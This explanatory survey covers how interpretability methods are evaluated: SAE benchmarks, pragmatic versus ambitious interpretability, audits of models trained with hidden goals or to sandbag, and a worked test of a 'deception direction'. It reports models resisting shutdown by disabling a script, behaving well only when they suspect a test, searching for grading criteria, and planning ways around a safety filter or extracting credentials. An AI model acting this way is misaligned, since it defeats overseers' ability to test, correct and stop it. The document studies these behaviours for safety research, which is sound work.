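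The two results aren't directly comparable. Jørgensen and Hansen tested simple tags that some SAE entry already matched well, whereas Wu and colleagues tested whatever the public lists contained. Prompting also scored higher with the new tags than with the old labels, so the concepts were probably easier. But SAEs nearly closed the gap with prompting on the part of the score that measures whether the concept appears, and easier concepts alone wouldn't obviously explain that. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned their settings on one layer and seven forums, and steering also worked on a layer they hadn't used for tuning. The reply shows that well-chosen entries can steer, but not that an SAE will have a good entry for a concept someone needs.

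### Sparse autoencoders as probes

Researchers can also train a probe on SAE entries instead of raw activations. Since only a few entries are active at a time, such a probe might need less data or be less affected by coincidental patterns in it. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this in early 2025 for detecting harmful requests. Ordinary linear probes did better, and the team moved much of its effort away from SAEs.

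Kantamneni and colleagues ran a broader test, on 113 datasets, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) cites it as one of the papers that questioned how SAEs compare with supervised methods. The number of datasets matters because some barely separate the methods. On one dataset every listed score is above 0.99, while on another the scores range from 0.55 to 0.86.

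*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compares kinds of SAE with one another, whereas the results above concern whether to use an SAE at all. It scored more than 200 SAEs of seven kinds on eight measures. Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight, even though they reconstructed activations slightly less well than some others. Researchers had mostly been redesigning SAEs to improve reconstruction at a given sparsity, and Karvonen and colleagues concluded that such gains do not reliably improve performance on practical tasks.

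Two of the five wins were on measures that Karvonen and colleagues designed. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are male, so that it partly detects gender. Researchers zero the SAE entries most associated with gender and check whether the classifier gets better at detecting the profession. In targeted probe perturbation, they train a probe for each profession, zero the entries that matter most for one probe, and check whether the others still work.

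Chanin, who also worked on SAEBench, audited it in 2026 and recommends dropping both targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal. When he reran one version of targeted probe perturbation on the same SAE with different random seeds, the standard deviation was 23% of the average score. With 500 entries zeroed, scores on both measures fell during training, which would mean that SAEs get worse as they learn. Chanin also trained SAEs on artificial activations made from 16,384 known features. When he zeroed many entries, spurious correlation removal tended to give higher scores to SAEs that had recovered those features less well.

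The remaining measures are poor at detecting small differences between SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE three times each, and only seven of 34 scores separated the variants with confidence. Four of the seven were basic reconstruction scores, and two came from probing on the 113 datasets. The measures' rankings agreed moderately for SAEs that differed a lot, with an average correlation of 0.44. For the similar variants, the average was 0.08, which is close to no agreement.

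The claim that Matryoshka SAEs beat very different designs at separating concepts is therefore more believable than most claims about small improvements to one design. Reconstruction error is the steadiest measure available, but it isn't enough on its own, which is why SAEBench exists.

### Small tasks, assumed variables and tuning to the score

Most of MIB's tasks have single-token answers, and its largest model has 8 billion parameters. Mueller and colleagues point out that the science questions come from a test people use to evaluate language models, and they intend to keep extending the benchmark. But rankings changed even between its small models. On the indirect-object task, one shared-task entry, which scores whole paths through the network, had a CMD of 0.02 for GPT-2 and 0.57 for Qwen. Its success on GPT-2 didn't carry over to a model a few times larger, so a method's success on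 small models may not carry over to frontier models.

The variable track also depends on guesses about how models work. Every method scored around 30% when looking for the carried one in Gemma's addition, which is no better than chance. Gemma reads numbers one digit at a time, and Mueller and colleagues suggest that it may have no such variable, or may store it nonlinearly. The low scores could also mean that the methods failed, and the benchmark can't rule that out. It can still compare methods on variables that some of them do find, such as the position of the right answer. Testing for known variables favours methods like DAS, which need the variable to be specified in advance. Many researchers use SAEs to find variables nobody has thought of, and neither MIB nor AxBench measures how well SAEs do that.

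Competition also creates a risk that teams will improve their scores without explaining the model better. The private test set prevents them from memorising examples, but they can still build circuits that suit the metric. On Gemma's indirect-object task, the highest CPR was 3.20, so across circuit sizes, the circuits favoured the right answer about three times as strongly as the model did. Such circuits are useful for finding the components that help, but they describe the model poorly. Reporting CMD alongside CPR reveals some of this mismatch, and comparing the circuits with a known one would reveal more. None of the shared-task entries has a score on MIB's known circuit, so it is unclear whether the teams that improved on the baselines also got better at finding the right edges.

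## Should methods be judged by usefulness or by understanding?

A method can top MIB's rankings without helping anyone decide whether a model is safe to release. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind gave up the goal of complete reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). The team now picks problems that matter for the safety of future AI systems and judges methods by how much they help solve them. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published the same month by Leo Gao of OpenAI, defends the older goal of fully understanding how networks work.

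### Proxy tasks and simple methods

The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), mostly trying to improve reconstruction at a given sparsity. The scores improved, but nobody could say what a smaller but nonzero error meant. The team learned more from trying SAEs on practical tasks, including probing tests, where the results were disappointing.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team now starts from a "North Star", an aim that would help advanced AI go well, such as finding hidden goals in powerful future models. Those models don't exist yet, so researchers need a proxy task they can attempt today. For example, they can train a current model to have a secret goal and see whether colleagues who don't know the goal can find it. The team considers a proxy task good if succeeding at it would convince you that you had got closer to the North Star.

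The team's main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In alignment tests before release, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0% because it had become good at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction for this "evaluation awareness" from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better.

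The direction may also have contained something related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. The DeepMind team doubts that this happened but says researchers should check for it.

The team also recommends trying the simplest method first. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through maths problems and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even after an instruction to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. They added a line to the prompt saying that shutdown took absolute precedence, and the model then always complied. They never looked at an activation. (Another group later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the extra line, so the explanation may not cover every model.)

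Google DeepMind gives several reasons for doubting that complete reverse-engineering is achievable. Larger dictionaries keep revealing concepts that smaller ones had left in the reconstruction error. Models compensate for ablated parts, as GPT-2 small does with its backup heads. Current models also work as agents over many steps, with some randomness at each step. The team guesses that networks have some readable structure behind their most important behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb that may never be worth explaining. It still regards attempting complete reverse-engineering as one reasonable bet among several.

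### The case for full understanding

Gao compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by adding print statements. Each one reveals a little, and the programmer builds up a picture that may be wrong. A debugger shows many mistaken assumptions at once. He expects the difference to matter most when a model's outward behaviour fits several hypotheses, for example when the model may be hiding its intentions.

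His other argument is that future systems will probably look very different from current ones. If researchers know why a safety technique works, they have some idea of when it will stop working. Nobody knows why the Sonnet 4.5 direction works, so it could stop working in a later model without warning.

Gao also disputes the idea that only practical tasks give useful feedback. Researchers can instead replace a model's activations with ones simulated from written explanations and check whether it still performs well, or apply causal scrubbing to a circuit. He says every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests anyone can think of. Researchers therefore have to start with weaker tests and tighten them as methods improve.

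As evidence of progress, Gao cites his team's research on language models trained so that most of their parameters are zero. The team explained some simple behaviours with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels (a channel is one of the numbers that an attention head handles). By comparison, the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small has 26 heads of 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels. Gao's team also used a stricter ablation, replacing everything outside the circuit with averages over all the training text, whereas Wang and colleagues used template averages.

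The comparison favors Gao's models, though, because his team built them to be readable, unlike GPT-2. Gao admits that randomly chosen neurons in the sparse models are generally much less interpretable than those in the published circuits. He hopes to build a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, a 2018 model, and learn from it how to interpret larger models.

Companies have made related arguments. Anthropic's *Interpretability Dreams* (2023) defended focusing on superposition because the company's longer-term hopes for interpretability depended on solving it. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* rejects the idea that AI has to be a black box, and Goodfire's *Intentional Design* proposes using interpretability to steer what models learn in training. That would be much more useful than better monitoring, and it would be easier to achieve if most neurons are readable, as Goodfire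 claims, though the company has a commercial interest in being right.

One commenter on Gao's post objects that nobody could hold all the detail of a large model in their head, and that being certain of the answer to even one question would require ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the network that could make the answer wrong. The commenter asks why the research shouldn't be called pragmatic if it aims only for more robust answers than other methods give. This seems a good objection to full understanding as a target, but a weaker one to the research itself, most of which the commenter wants to continue.

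### When a method works but explains nothing

Subtracting a direction from Sonnet 4.5's activations changed the test results, which made it a success by the standard of the task, but it didn't explain how the model recognised tests or why recognising them changed its behaviour. If such tasks decide which research continues, methods that help researchers understand the model will often lose to simpler ones that don't. In AxBench, for example, prompting was better at steering than every method that used activations.

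Proxy tasks can also stop measuring progress towards the goal. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* supports DeepMind's change of direction but warns that the harder researchers optimise for a proxy, the more likely it is to diverge from what they care about. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that detects only thoughts as explicit as "I should lie now". The detector could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss all strategic deception.

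The Sonnet 4.5 case shows how easily this could happen. If Lindsey's team had tried many directions and kept the one that produced the most misalignment, it might have picked one that causes misalignment. It was safer to choose directions by how well they suppressed evaluation awareness and ignore the misalignment rate. But this didn't settle the choice, because according to Google DeepMind, many directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it more likely to resort to blackmail. The researchers had to investigate further to learn what each direction did, so even the pragmatists' favourite example required some understanding.

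Defenders of proxy tasks reply that these tasks can test understanding directly. If one direction controls refusal, removing it should make the model answer harmful requests, and researchers can check whether it does. Google DeepMind wants such predictions to be about behaviour. "Steering with this vector increases blackmail" is better evidence than "this SAE entry has causal effects and its examples look like evaluation awareness".

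Testing explanations on practical tasks rules out those that predict nothing, but it can't distinguish between explanations that make the same prediction. Méloux and colleagues found thousands of such explanations for their XOR networks. A researcher who needs to know which explanation is right has to find an experiment for which they predict different results, and a task chosen for its practical value may not provide one.

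Another objection is that judging research by its usefulness could keep valuable work from being started. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world, least of all within ten years. Another replies that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. Google DeepMind's team concedes that undirected research may produce the biggest discoveries, and its members disagree about how much of it to do. But the team thinks researchers already favour such work because they enjoy it, and suggests checking after about two weeks whether an exploration is leading anywhere.

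The work of Lindsey's team doesn't fit that advice well. The team began one project with the question "What is the Assistant?" and worked for a month or two without a clear goal. It then found a direction for the model's assistant persona, and only later applied it to tasks such as resisting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind accepts that starting with a proxy task might not have worked here. It attributes the team's success to good judgment and early access to new models, which most researchers lack.

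### Six aims, six different winners

Barez and colleagues divide the field into six orientations, including the pragmatic and ambitious programmes. The table applies each to the problem of a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test. The last column gives the survey's ratings of how well each orientation handles a deceptive model.

| Orientation | Aim for this model | What would count as the best method | Robustness to deception |
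| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pragmatic | Get meaningful test results now | The simplest thing that suppresses the suspicion, such as a steering vector | Medium |
| Ambitious | Explain completely how suspicion changes behaviour | A circuit that survives the strictest causal tests | High |
| Developmental | Learn how the suspicion formed during training | A measure that marks when the mechanism appears | Unknown |
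| Across time | Predict the suspicion early and prevent it | An accurate forecast, plus a change to training that works | Unknown |
| Introspective | Have the model report its own suspicion | Self-reports that agree with interventions | Low |
| Automated | Search the whole model for signs of suspicion | The pipeline with the widest reliable coverage | Low |

Changing the aim can reverse how methods rank. SAEs performed worse than simpler methods when researchers already knew what concept they wanted, but Google DeepMind still considers them powerful for open-ended discovery, which is what an automated search needs. A probe that detects deception poorly in finished models could be the best choice for someone studying how models change during training, if it gave a warning halfway through.

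Developmental research uses measures that would matter little in the other comparisons. The local learning coefficient, for example, estimates a model's effective complexity, which can differ between two models with the same training loss. It can help researchers identify when a model changed, but an auditor can't use it to determine whether the model is lying now.

Introspective methods need only a chat window, so anyone can use them. But Barez and colleagues regard self-reports as weak evidence, because a model may make up a plausible explanation or have an incentive to mislead. If a self-report attributes an answer to some piece of information, researchers should change that information inside the model and see whether the answer changes. Automated methods can also produce unreliable explanations, because one language model describing millions of features can repeat the same mistake across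 all of them. The survey suggests that people check a random sample of the descriptions, for example 5%.

The ratings are the survey's judgments, not experimental results. The ambitious programme's "High" rating describes what complete understanding would offer if achieved. Barez and colleagues say that current tools fall far short of that, so the rating is no reason to rely on today's circuits to guard against a deceptive model. The categories also overlap. Automation, in particular, is both an aim and a way to pursue the others.

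### Auditing models with planted secrets

Blind audits come closest to a contest that both sides accept. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training scored answers, and to conceal that objective. Three of the four teams auditing the model found the objective. Google DeepMind praises the exercise but notes that the teams received a dataset containing some obviously suspicious training documents. Some of the successful approaches therefore amounted to a sophisticated text search, which might not work on a model whose goal arose by accident.

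In a later exercise, Jordan Taylor and colleagues used models that deliberately underperformed on tests of their abilities. Auditors who could only chat with the models failed to identify them.

Human teams can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent as the auditor instead. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to Russia's geopolitical interests. Half the models learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from fictional documents describing it. The team then trained all of them not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which makes 56 models.

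The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each tool, making ten guesses per run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. This is generous, since a real auditor wouldn't know which of the ten to believe.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Messages the model writes in the user's place, with a helper | 53.2% |
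| Answers with a forced opening, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Any of the top three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't look inside the model. They rely on a helper that writes many varied prompts, runs them all and returns the results. Without the helper, these tools added nothing.

Tools that use activations helped on only some models. On those trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. Activation oracles and one kind of steering helped most, while the logit lens and SAEs added little on any type of model. Steering towards honesty did harm partly because the models confessed to faults they didn't have, which led the agent to pursue false leads.

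SAEs did help in one case. The agent found a hidden bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAEs, whose active entries concerned AI governance. But it found the bias in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with each of two tools that had helpers. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE entries pointed to competitive programming, but the agent still asked generic questions about coding. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap. A more capable agent than Haiku 4.5 might close some of it, so we can't conclude from the low scores that the activations lacked the information.

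The best tool's 58% success rate is also a poor guide to real audits. Continuing raw text worked best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, with success rates above 80%, probably because it resembles their training. For models trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confession, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. A model that developed a hidden goal by accident would not have been trained on thousands of documents describing that goal.

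AuditBench also doesn't score explanations of why a model behaves as it does. Its results are good evidence for starting with prompts when looking for a hidden behaviour, but they provide little evidence about whether understanding a mechanism would help researchers fix it, as Gao hopes.

### What system cards use interpretability for

A system card is the report on testing and risks that a developer publishes with a new model. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) uses several of these methods. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the card, reports that analysis of the model's internals suggested that in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, the model privately considered that it might be in a test. Nobody can check directly whether the model did so, and the same is true of the similar results for Claude Opus 4.6, so the figure is more useful as a warning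 about the test results than as a measurement.

Anthropic also used SAEs to monitor training. It picked features for concepts such as deception, reward hacking and evaluation awareness, and flagged transcripts where any of these features was more active than in about 99% of a reference set. Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts and removed uninteresting ones, such as those where the model was only reading about deception. People reviewed the most worrying of the rest.

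In one transcript, an SAE entry labelled "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched the file system for the criteria for grading its work. The commands were visible in the transcript, so the SAE's contribution was to pick this transcript out. Comparing it with a monitor that only read the text would show how much the SAE added. Anthropic says it never used the entries as a direct training signal, which matters because a model trained to avoid triggering a monitor may learn to hide its reasoning from it.

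In another case, two methods together gave a better account than either alone. A safety filter blocked the model from adding a dangerous setting to a script, and the model planned a way around the block. SAE entries for evasion and secrecy became active, which suggested guilty concealment. But the text from an activation verbaliser, which can include invented details, described the model as treating its workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the model represented its action as getting around a check, but not that it thought this was wrong.

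Steering experiments were also hard to interpret. In another session, an early version of the model lacked the credentials for a task and tried to extract them from another program's memory. Strongly amplifying an entry for "unsafe and risky code" made it stop and refuse, while suppressing the entry made it pursue the task by ordinary means. Both changes reduced the credential hunting, so someone who had tried only amplification would have concluded that the entry prevents the behaviour, and someone who had tried only suppression would have concluded that the entry causes it.

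Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that when the model takes reckless actions, it is sometimes aware that they are transgressive. The April findings suggest reading "aware" cautiously, since a model can represent that an action breaks a rule without judging the action wrong. The June card also reports that the model often suspects it is being tested without saying so.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team applied the simplest-method-first rule in its work for the 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro. The team read through transcripts from the model's training and, according to Google DeepMind, found some evaluation awareness and signs of frustration, such as "My trust in reality is fading".

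These methods are better at finding problems than at ruling them out. *Section 4a*, another summary of the Mythos Preview card, reports that Anthropic found no coherent misaligned goals in the model. SAE monitoring is only weak evidence for that finding, because it covers concepts that someone listed or noticed in a transcript. Barez and colleagues recommend the ambitious programme to anyone who wants to guarantee that harmful behaviour is absent, but no developer can yet get that guarantee from it.

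## What would make an interpretability claim well founded?

When Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 is sometimes aware that it is breaking a rule, a reader could take this to mean three things, each of which needs different evidence. It could mean that researchers can read the information from the model's activations, which is the only one of the three claims that an accurate probe supports. It could mean that changing those activations also changes what the model does, which researchers need an intervention to show. Or it could mean that the awareness explains how the model will act in situations nobody has tried yet. To support that claim, researchers have to predict what the model will do in such situations and then check.

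### Matching the wording to the evidence

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to begin by naming the exact quantity they are measuring, which statisticians call an estimand. For example, "the accuracy of a probe for plural nouns at layer 8" is an estimand, but "how the model represents plurals" doesn't specify what to measure. Their checklist then covers what kind of evidence the method provides, what kind the claim requires, which other explanations remain possible, which settings the researcher varied, and which models and tasks the result applies to. If the claim requires stronger evidence than the method provides, the researcher can run another experiment or weaken the claim.

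A claim about new inputs is easy to confuse with a claim on the top rung of Pearl's ladder, which concerns a single case. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) gives the example of asking whether the aspirin stopped your headache.

Researchers can test a counterfactual claim about a network by rerunning the network on the same prompt with one activation changed. They still have to decide what to change it to and what to hold fixed, which is partly why Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims hard to verify. Even a clear result for one prompt doesn't show that the same change would work on another. Joshi and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, and cite model edits that stopped working when someone paraphrased the prompt.

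Joshi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 label 186 claims from 50 papers to find out how often the papers' wording goes beyond their evidence. Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 53.5% used language that could suggest more than the method had established. Typical cases were calling the result of a patching experiment "the circuit", which suggests there is only one, and writing that a model "encodes" something after only training a probe. The average rate was 64% for papers on circuit discovery and 35% for applied papers. The rate was about 53% both in abstracts and in the rest of the papers, so lack of space doesn't explain the problem.

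These percentages depend heavily on how the claims are coded. The count treats "may encode" the same as "encodes". When Joshi and colleagues excused claims whose only fault was a conventional phrase such as "the circuit", the rate fell to 47%. When they ran the same language model again with a single fixed prompt, it flagged 42%. Ratings of claim strength from seven language models agreed only moderately.

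Joshi and colleagues aren't entirely consistent in how they classify words. Their instructions for labelling papers put "encodes" on the top rung of the ladder, but their checklist for researchers gives "X encodes Y" as an example from the bottom rung. They warn against treating the count as evidence that the findings are wrong, since one of the papers with overly strong wording reported a result that several groups had replicated. The count is better evidence that common verbs have no agreed meaning, so a reader who sees "encodes" can't tell whether anyone intervened on the model.

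### Five things to measure

Barez and colleagues propose evaluating every method on five dimensions:

- attribution faithfulness, or whether the importance a method assigns to a component matches what happens when researchers change that component;
- completeness, or how much of the behaviour the identified components account for;
- stability, or whether the result survives changes that shouldn't matter, such as a new random seed or a paraphrased prompt;
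- causal validity, or whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour;
- human interpretability, or whether the explanation helps people predict or fix what the model does.

Most of these have simple formulas. Let $M$ be the model's average score on some behaviour, $M_{-S}$ its score after researchers ablate a set of components $S$, and $M_S$ its score after they ablate everything except $S$. Then

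$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{M_{-S}}{M}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{M_S}{M}$$

If ablating $S$ lowers the score from 80 to 20, necessity is 0.75. If keeping only $S$ gives a score of 60, sufficiency is also 0.75.

Both formulas work only if a score of zero means the behaviour is absent. Suppose a model gets 100% on a true-or-false quiz, where guessing gives 50%. Ablating everything it needs for the quiz gives a necessity of only 0.5, and keeping only parts it doesn't need still gives a sufficiency of 0.5. The recovery score used in activation patching avoids this problem by first subtracting a reference value.

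Specificity compares the effect on the target behaviour with the effects on other behaviours:

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{|s_B|}{\sum_{B'} |s_{B'}|}$$

Here $s_B$ is the drop in the score for the target behaviour $B$ when researchers ablate $S$, and the sum covers the target and some control behaviours. With three controls, an ablation that damages all four behaviours equally has a specificity of 0.25. Specificity depends on which controls the researcher picks, so a careless choice can hide side effects.

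For stability across random seeds, the researcher runs the method $K$ times and compares every pair of runs:

$$\text{seed stability} = \frac{1}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \text{Align}(F_i, F_j)$$

$F_i$ is the set of features or components found in run $i$, and Align measures how similar two sets are. For two dictionaries, Align could be the average cosine similarity between their paired entries. If three runs have pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, the stability is 0.6. This average doesn't show that two of the runs agreed closely and the third differed from both, so Barez and colleagues also want researchers to report which findings are stable and which are not.

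One measure of an intervention's consistency across paraphrases is 1 minus the ratio of the variance of its effects to the mean of their squares. Effects of 4 and 2 on two versions of a prompt give 0.9. Effects of 3 and −3 give 0, because the intervention pushes the model in opposite directions depending on the wording.

None of these numbers means much without a comparison. A null model shows what score a method gets when there is nothing to find, and a baseline shows what a simpler method gets on the same problem. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing each ablation with an ablation of the same number of randomly chosen components, and comparing new methods with random directions, principal components, single neurons and, where labels exist, probes.

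*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) describes a circuit that failed such a comparison. An AI agent had looked for the components a language model uses to handle unanswerable questions. Ablating the circuit the agent found had only 0.73 times the effect of ablating random components. Someone who saw only that the ablation damaged the model's answers might have thought the agent had succeeded.

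Some interpretability claims need a null model other than random components. Researchers need an untrained network to test whether an automated score for feature descriptions measures anything learned in training, and untrained networks have sometimes scored about as well as trained ones. To test whether a probe detects something in the model's internals or just the vocabulary of the text, they need a classifier that uses only the text.

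Barez and colleagues concede that their metrics aren't the only correct ones and that no theory determines what score counts as a pass. They also don't give a rule for combining the five dimensions, so there is no way to rank a method with good stability and poor causal validity against one with the opposite profile overall. This matters less when checking a single claim, because the claim determines which tests it has to pass.

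### A direction for deception

Suppose a researcher claims that a direction in a chat model's activations represents deception. To find it, the researcher had the model play a salesperson whose product has a fault, instructing it to hide the fault in half the conversations and admit it in the other half. The direction is the difference between the average activations in the two halves.

The researcher first uses the direction to distinguish lies from honest answers, and compares it with a random direction and a classifier that only counts words. The numbers are invented, and guessing would give 50% accuracy.

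| Test | Deception direction | Random direction | Word counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New sales conversations | 96% | 55% | 91% |
| Lies about whether code passed its tests | 72% | 51% | 53% |
| Bluffs in a card game | 54% | 50% | 51% |

The direction easily beats the random one on sales conversations, but word counts do almost as well, perhaps because the model writes "flawless" more often when it hides a fault. If the researcher had stopped there, the result would be weak evidence that the direction captures anything beyond vocabulary.

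The lies about code are more informative. Word counts fall almost to chance on them, while the direction still gets 72%, so it carries some information that transfers to a different kind of lie. But it hardly helps with bluffs, which is a serious problem for the claim that it represents deception in general.

Next, the researcher removes the direction by holding the activations along it at their average. This lowers the model's rate of lying from 80% to 20% in the conversations where it was supposed to lie, so necessity is $1 - 20/80 = 0.75$. Removing a random direction lowers the rate only to 79%, for a necessity of about 0.01.

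That comparison is too easy, because activations usually vary little along a random direction, so removing it changes almost nothing. A harder comparison is a politeness direction along which activations vary as much as they do along the deception direction. Removing the politeness direction lowers the rate to 64%, for a necessity of 0.2, so the deception direction passes this test too.

The direction does worse on sufficiency. The researcher keeps the dishonest conversations' values along the direction but replaces everything else in that layer with averages from the honest conversations. The model then lies 24% of the time, so sufficiency is $24/80 = 0.3$. Even 0.3 overstates the direction's effect, because the model states falsehoods in 12% of honest conversations, so replacing the whole layer would give 0.15. Most of what makes the model lie must be elsewhere in the layer's activations.

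Removing the direction also has side effects. Lying falls by 60 percentage points, but success at writing persuasive, honest adverts falls by 40, at playing a fictional villain by 15 and at arithmetic by 5. Specificity, the drop in lying divided by the sum of all four drops, is $60/120 = 0.5$. If the researcher hadn't thought to test adverts, the result would have been $60/80 = 0.75$.

The effect on adverts suggests that the model may have been selling harder whenever it hid the fault in the original conversations, so the direction could track persuasion as much as deception. Joshi and colleagues make this point about honesty and formality. If the two vary together in the examples, either label fits the data. A label therefore describes a direction together with the contrasting examples used to find it.

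To test whether the direction tracks deception or persuasion, the researcher needs conversations with lying alone, persuasion alone, both and neither. Honest persuasion shouldn't activate a direction that tracks only deception, and lying without persuasion shouldn't activate one that tracks only persuasion. Suppose the average activation is 0 with neither, 1.4 with lying alone, 2.1 with persuasion alone and 3.4 with both. The direction then responds to lying and persuasion, but more strongly to persuasion.

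Stability testing could have hidden this, because repeating the method on similar data can't correct a mistake that all the data share. Directions computed from different samples of the sales conversations are very similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.93. A direction computed from the conversations about code has a similarity of only 0.31 with the original, which is far above chance but much too low for the two to be the same direction.

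The name "deception direction" can also mislead people. Barez and colleagues measure an explanation's usefulness by how much it improves the accuracy of people's predictions about the model's behaviour. Suppose people predict correctly 60% of the time whether the altered model will bluff. After learning that its deception direction is gone, they expect it to stop bluffing, and their accuracy falls to 45%. The explanation's usefulness is therefore −15 percentage points.

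The researcher can still make the well-founded claim that in sales conversations with this model, removing the direction cuts instructed lies from 80% to 20% and also weakens honest persuasion. That could help someone building a sales assistant. But someone who used the direction to catch a coding agent lying about its tests would miss many lies and get false alarms from honest enthusiasm.

### What scientists and philosophers ask of an explanation

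Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that interpretability claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is falsifiable if some possible result would show it to be wrong. It is reproducible if repeated runs find the same mechanism and the result holds up under small changes. It is predictive if it implies something testable about conditions nobody has examined yet.

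They rate four families of methods by these standards.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention weights as explanations | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

None of the four meets all three standards. However, the ratings are judgments in a position paper, and Lee and colleagues give no scoring rule that another group could apply. The table leaves out circuit discovery and parameter decomposition but includes concept bottleneck models, which differ from the other methods because developers train them to base their predictions on expert-labelled concepts.

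Probing's "yes" for reproducibility depends on what researchers repeat. Probes trained on similar data usually agree, but Joshi and colleagues note that probes trained on different datasets can find different directions for the same concept, as in the deception example. The "no" for autoencoders fits the finding that many dictionary entries change with the random seed. Some entries reappear almost every time, though, so a claim about one of them could be reproducible even if the method as a whole isn't.

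For this reason, the three standards are more useful for judging claims than for judging methods. Researchers can use the same autoencoder to make a claim that is hard to disprove, such as "This dictionary entry is related to refusal", or one that an experiment could disprove, such as "Suppressing this entry will make the model answer at least half of the harmful requests it now refuses".

Lee and colleagues give an example where reproducibility isn't enough. A model translates "the doctor" into Spanish as the masculine "el doctor". Suppose all the doctors in its training data are men and all the men are doctors, and researchers find a neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form. They could repeat the experiment on similar sentences for years without learning whether the neuron responds to doctors or to men. If it responds to doctors, the model is choosing a gender because of a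 profession, which may be an unwanted bias. Testing the neuron on sentences about female doctors would help to determine which it responds to.

Researchers can also help keep a claim falsifiable by listing which situations count as examples of the concept before running the test. If they can redefine the concept after each failure, no result could count against the claim. For example, after the deception direction fails on card games, a researcher could argue, perhaps correctly, that bluffing isn't deception because the other players expect it.

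Philosophers of science have long discussed what makes one explanation better than another when both fit the data. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) turn some of the philosophers' criteria into a rubric with three levels per criterion. The top level of the causal-mechanistic criterion requires a complete causal account of the network from input to output, and the middle level requires an account of one part that could fit into a complete account. The indirect-object circuit seems to belong in the middle level because it leaves out the MLPs.

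Another criterion, unification, favours explanations that account for varied observations with one idea rather than a list of unrelated special cases. If sales lies and lies about code each needed their own direction, "one direction or the other" would cover both without unifying them. The nomological criterion (from the Greek word for law) favours explanations that rely on general principles, especially ones that apply in several places. An account of ten circuits that uses the same kind of attention head in each would do better than ten separate accounts.

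These criteria can help researchers choose between explanations that pass the same experiments, as often happens in interpretability. They are weaker evidence than the experiments, though. A network may use two unrelated mechanisms for two kinds of lie, in which case the unified explanation is false. A preference for unity is a good reason to look for a shared mechanism, but it shouldn't outweigh an intervention that fails to find one.

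### Auditing papers and rerunning their code

Careful authors can still reach opposite conclusions. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies, from 2023 and 2024, that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third paper, in 2025, showed that each was partly right, but that differences in their experiments had made the two studies impossible to compare.

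Lan and colleagues want an online platform where researchers can post replications, failed experiments, criticisms and partial results that wouldn't make a paper. Much of this material already exists in forum threads and Discord messages, where newcomers rarely find it. Users would also propose guidelines, link to evidence when debating them, and revise them as the evidence changed.

The first guidelines would be fairly basic. Researchers should run a method on a null baseline and check that its score drops, test it on random samples instead of hand-picked examples, report the cases where it fails, and follow a probe with an intervention. Someone who says a dictionary entry stands for a concept should also check how often the concept appears without activating the entry, because absorption could cause the entry to miss some cases.

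The platform would link each claim to the experiments and assumptions behind it. If someone showed one of those assumptions was false, everyone following the claim would get a warning. This would be especially useful for a claim like "this direction represents deception", which other researchers might use to build a monitor without reading how anyone found the direction.

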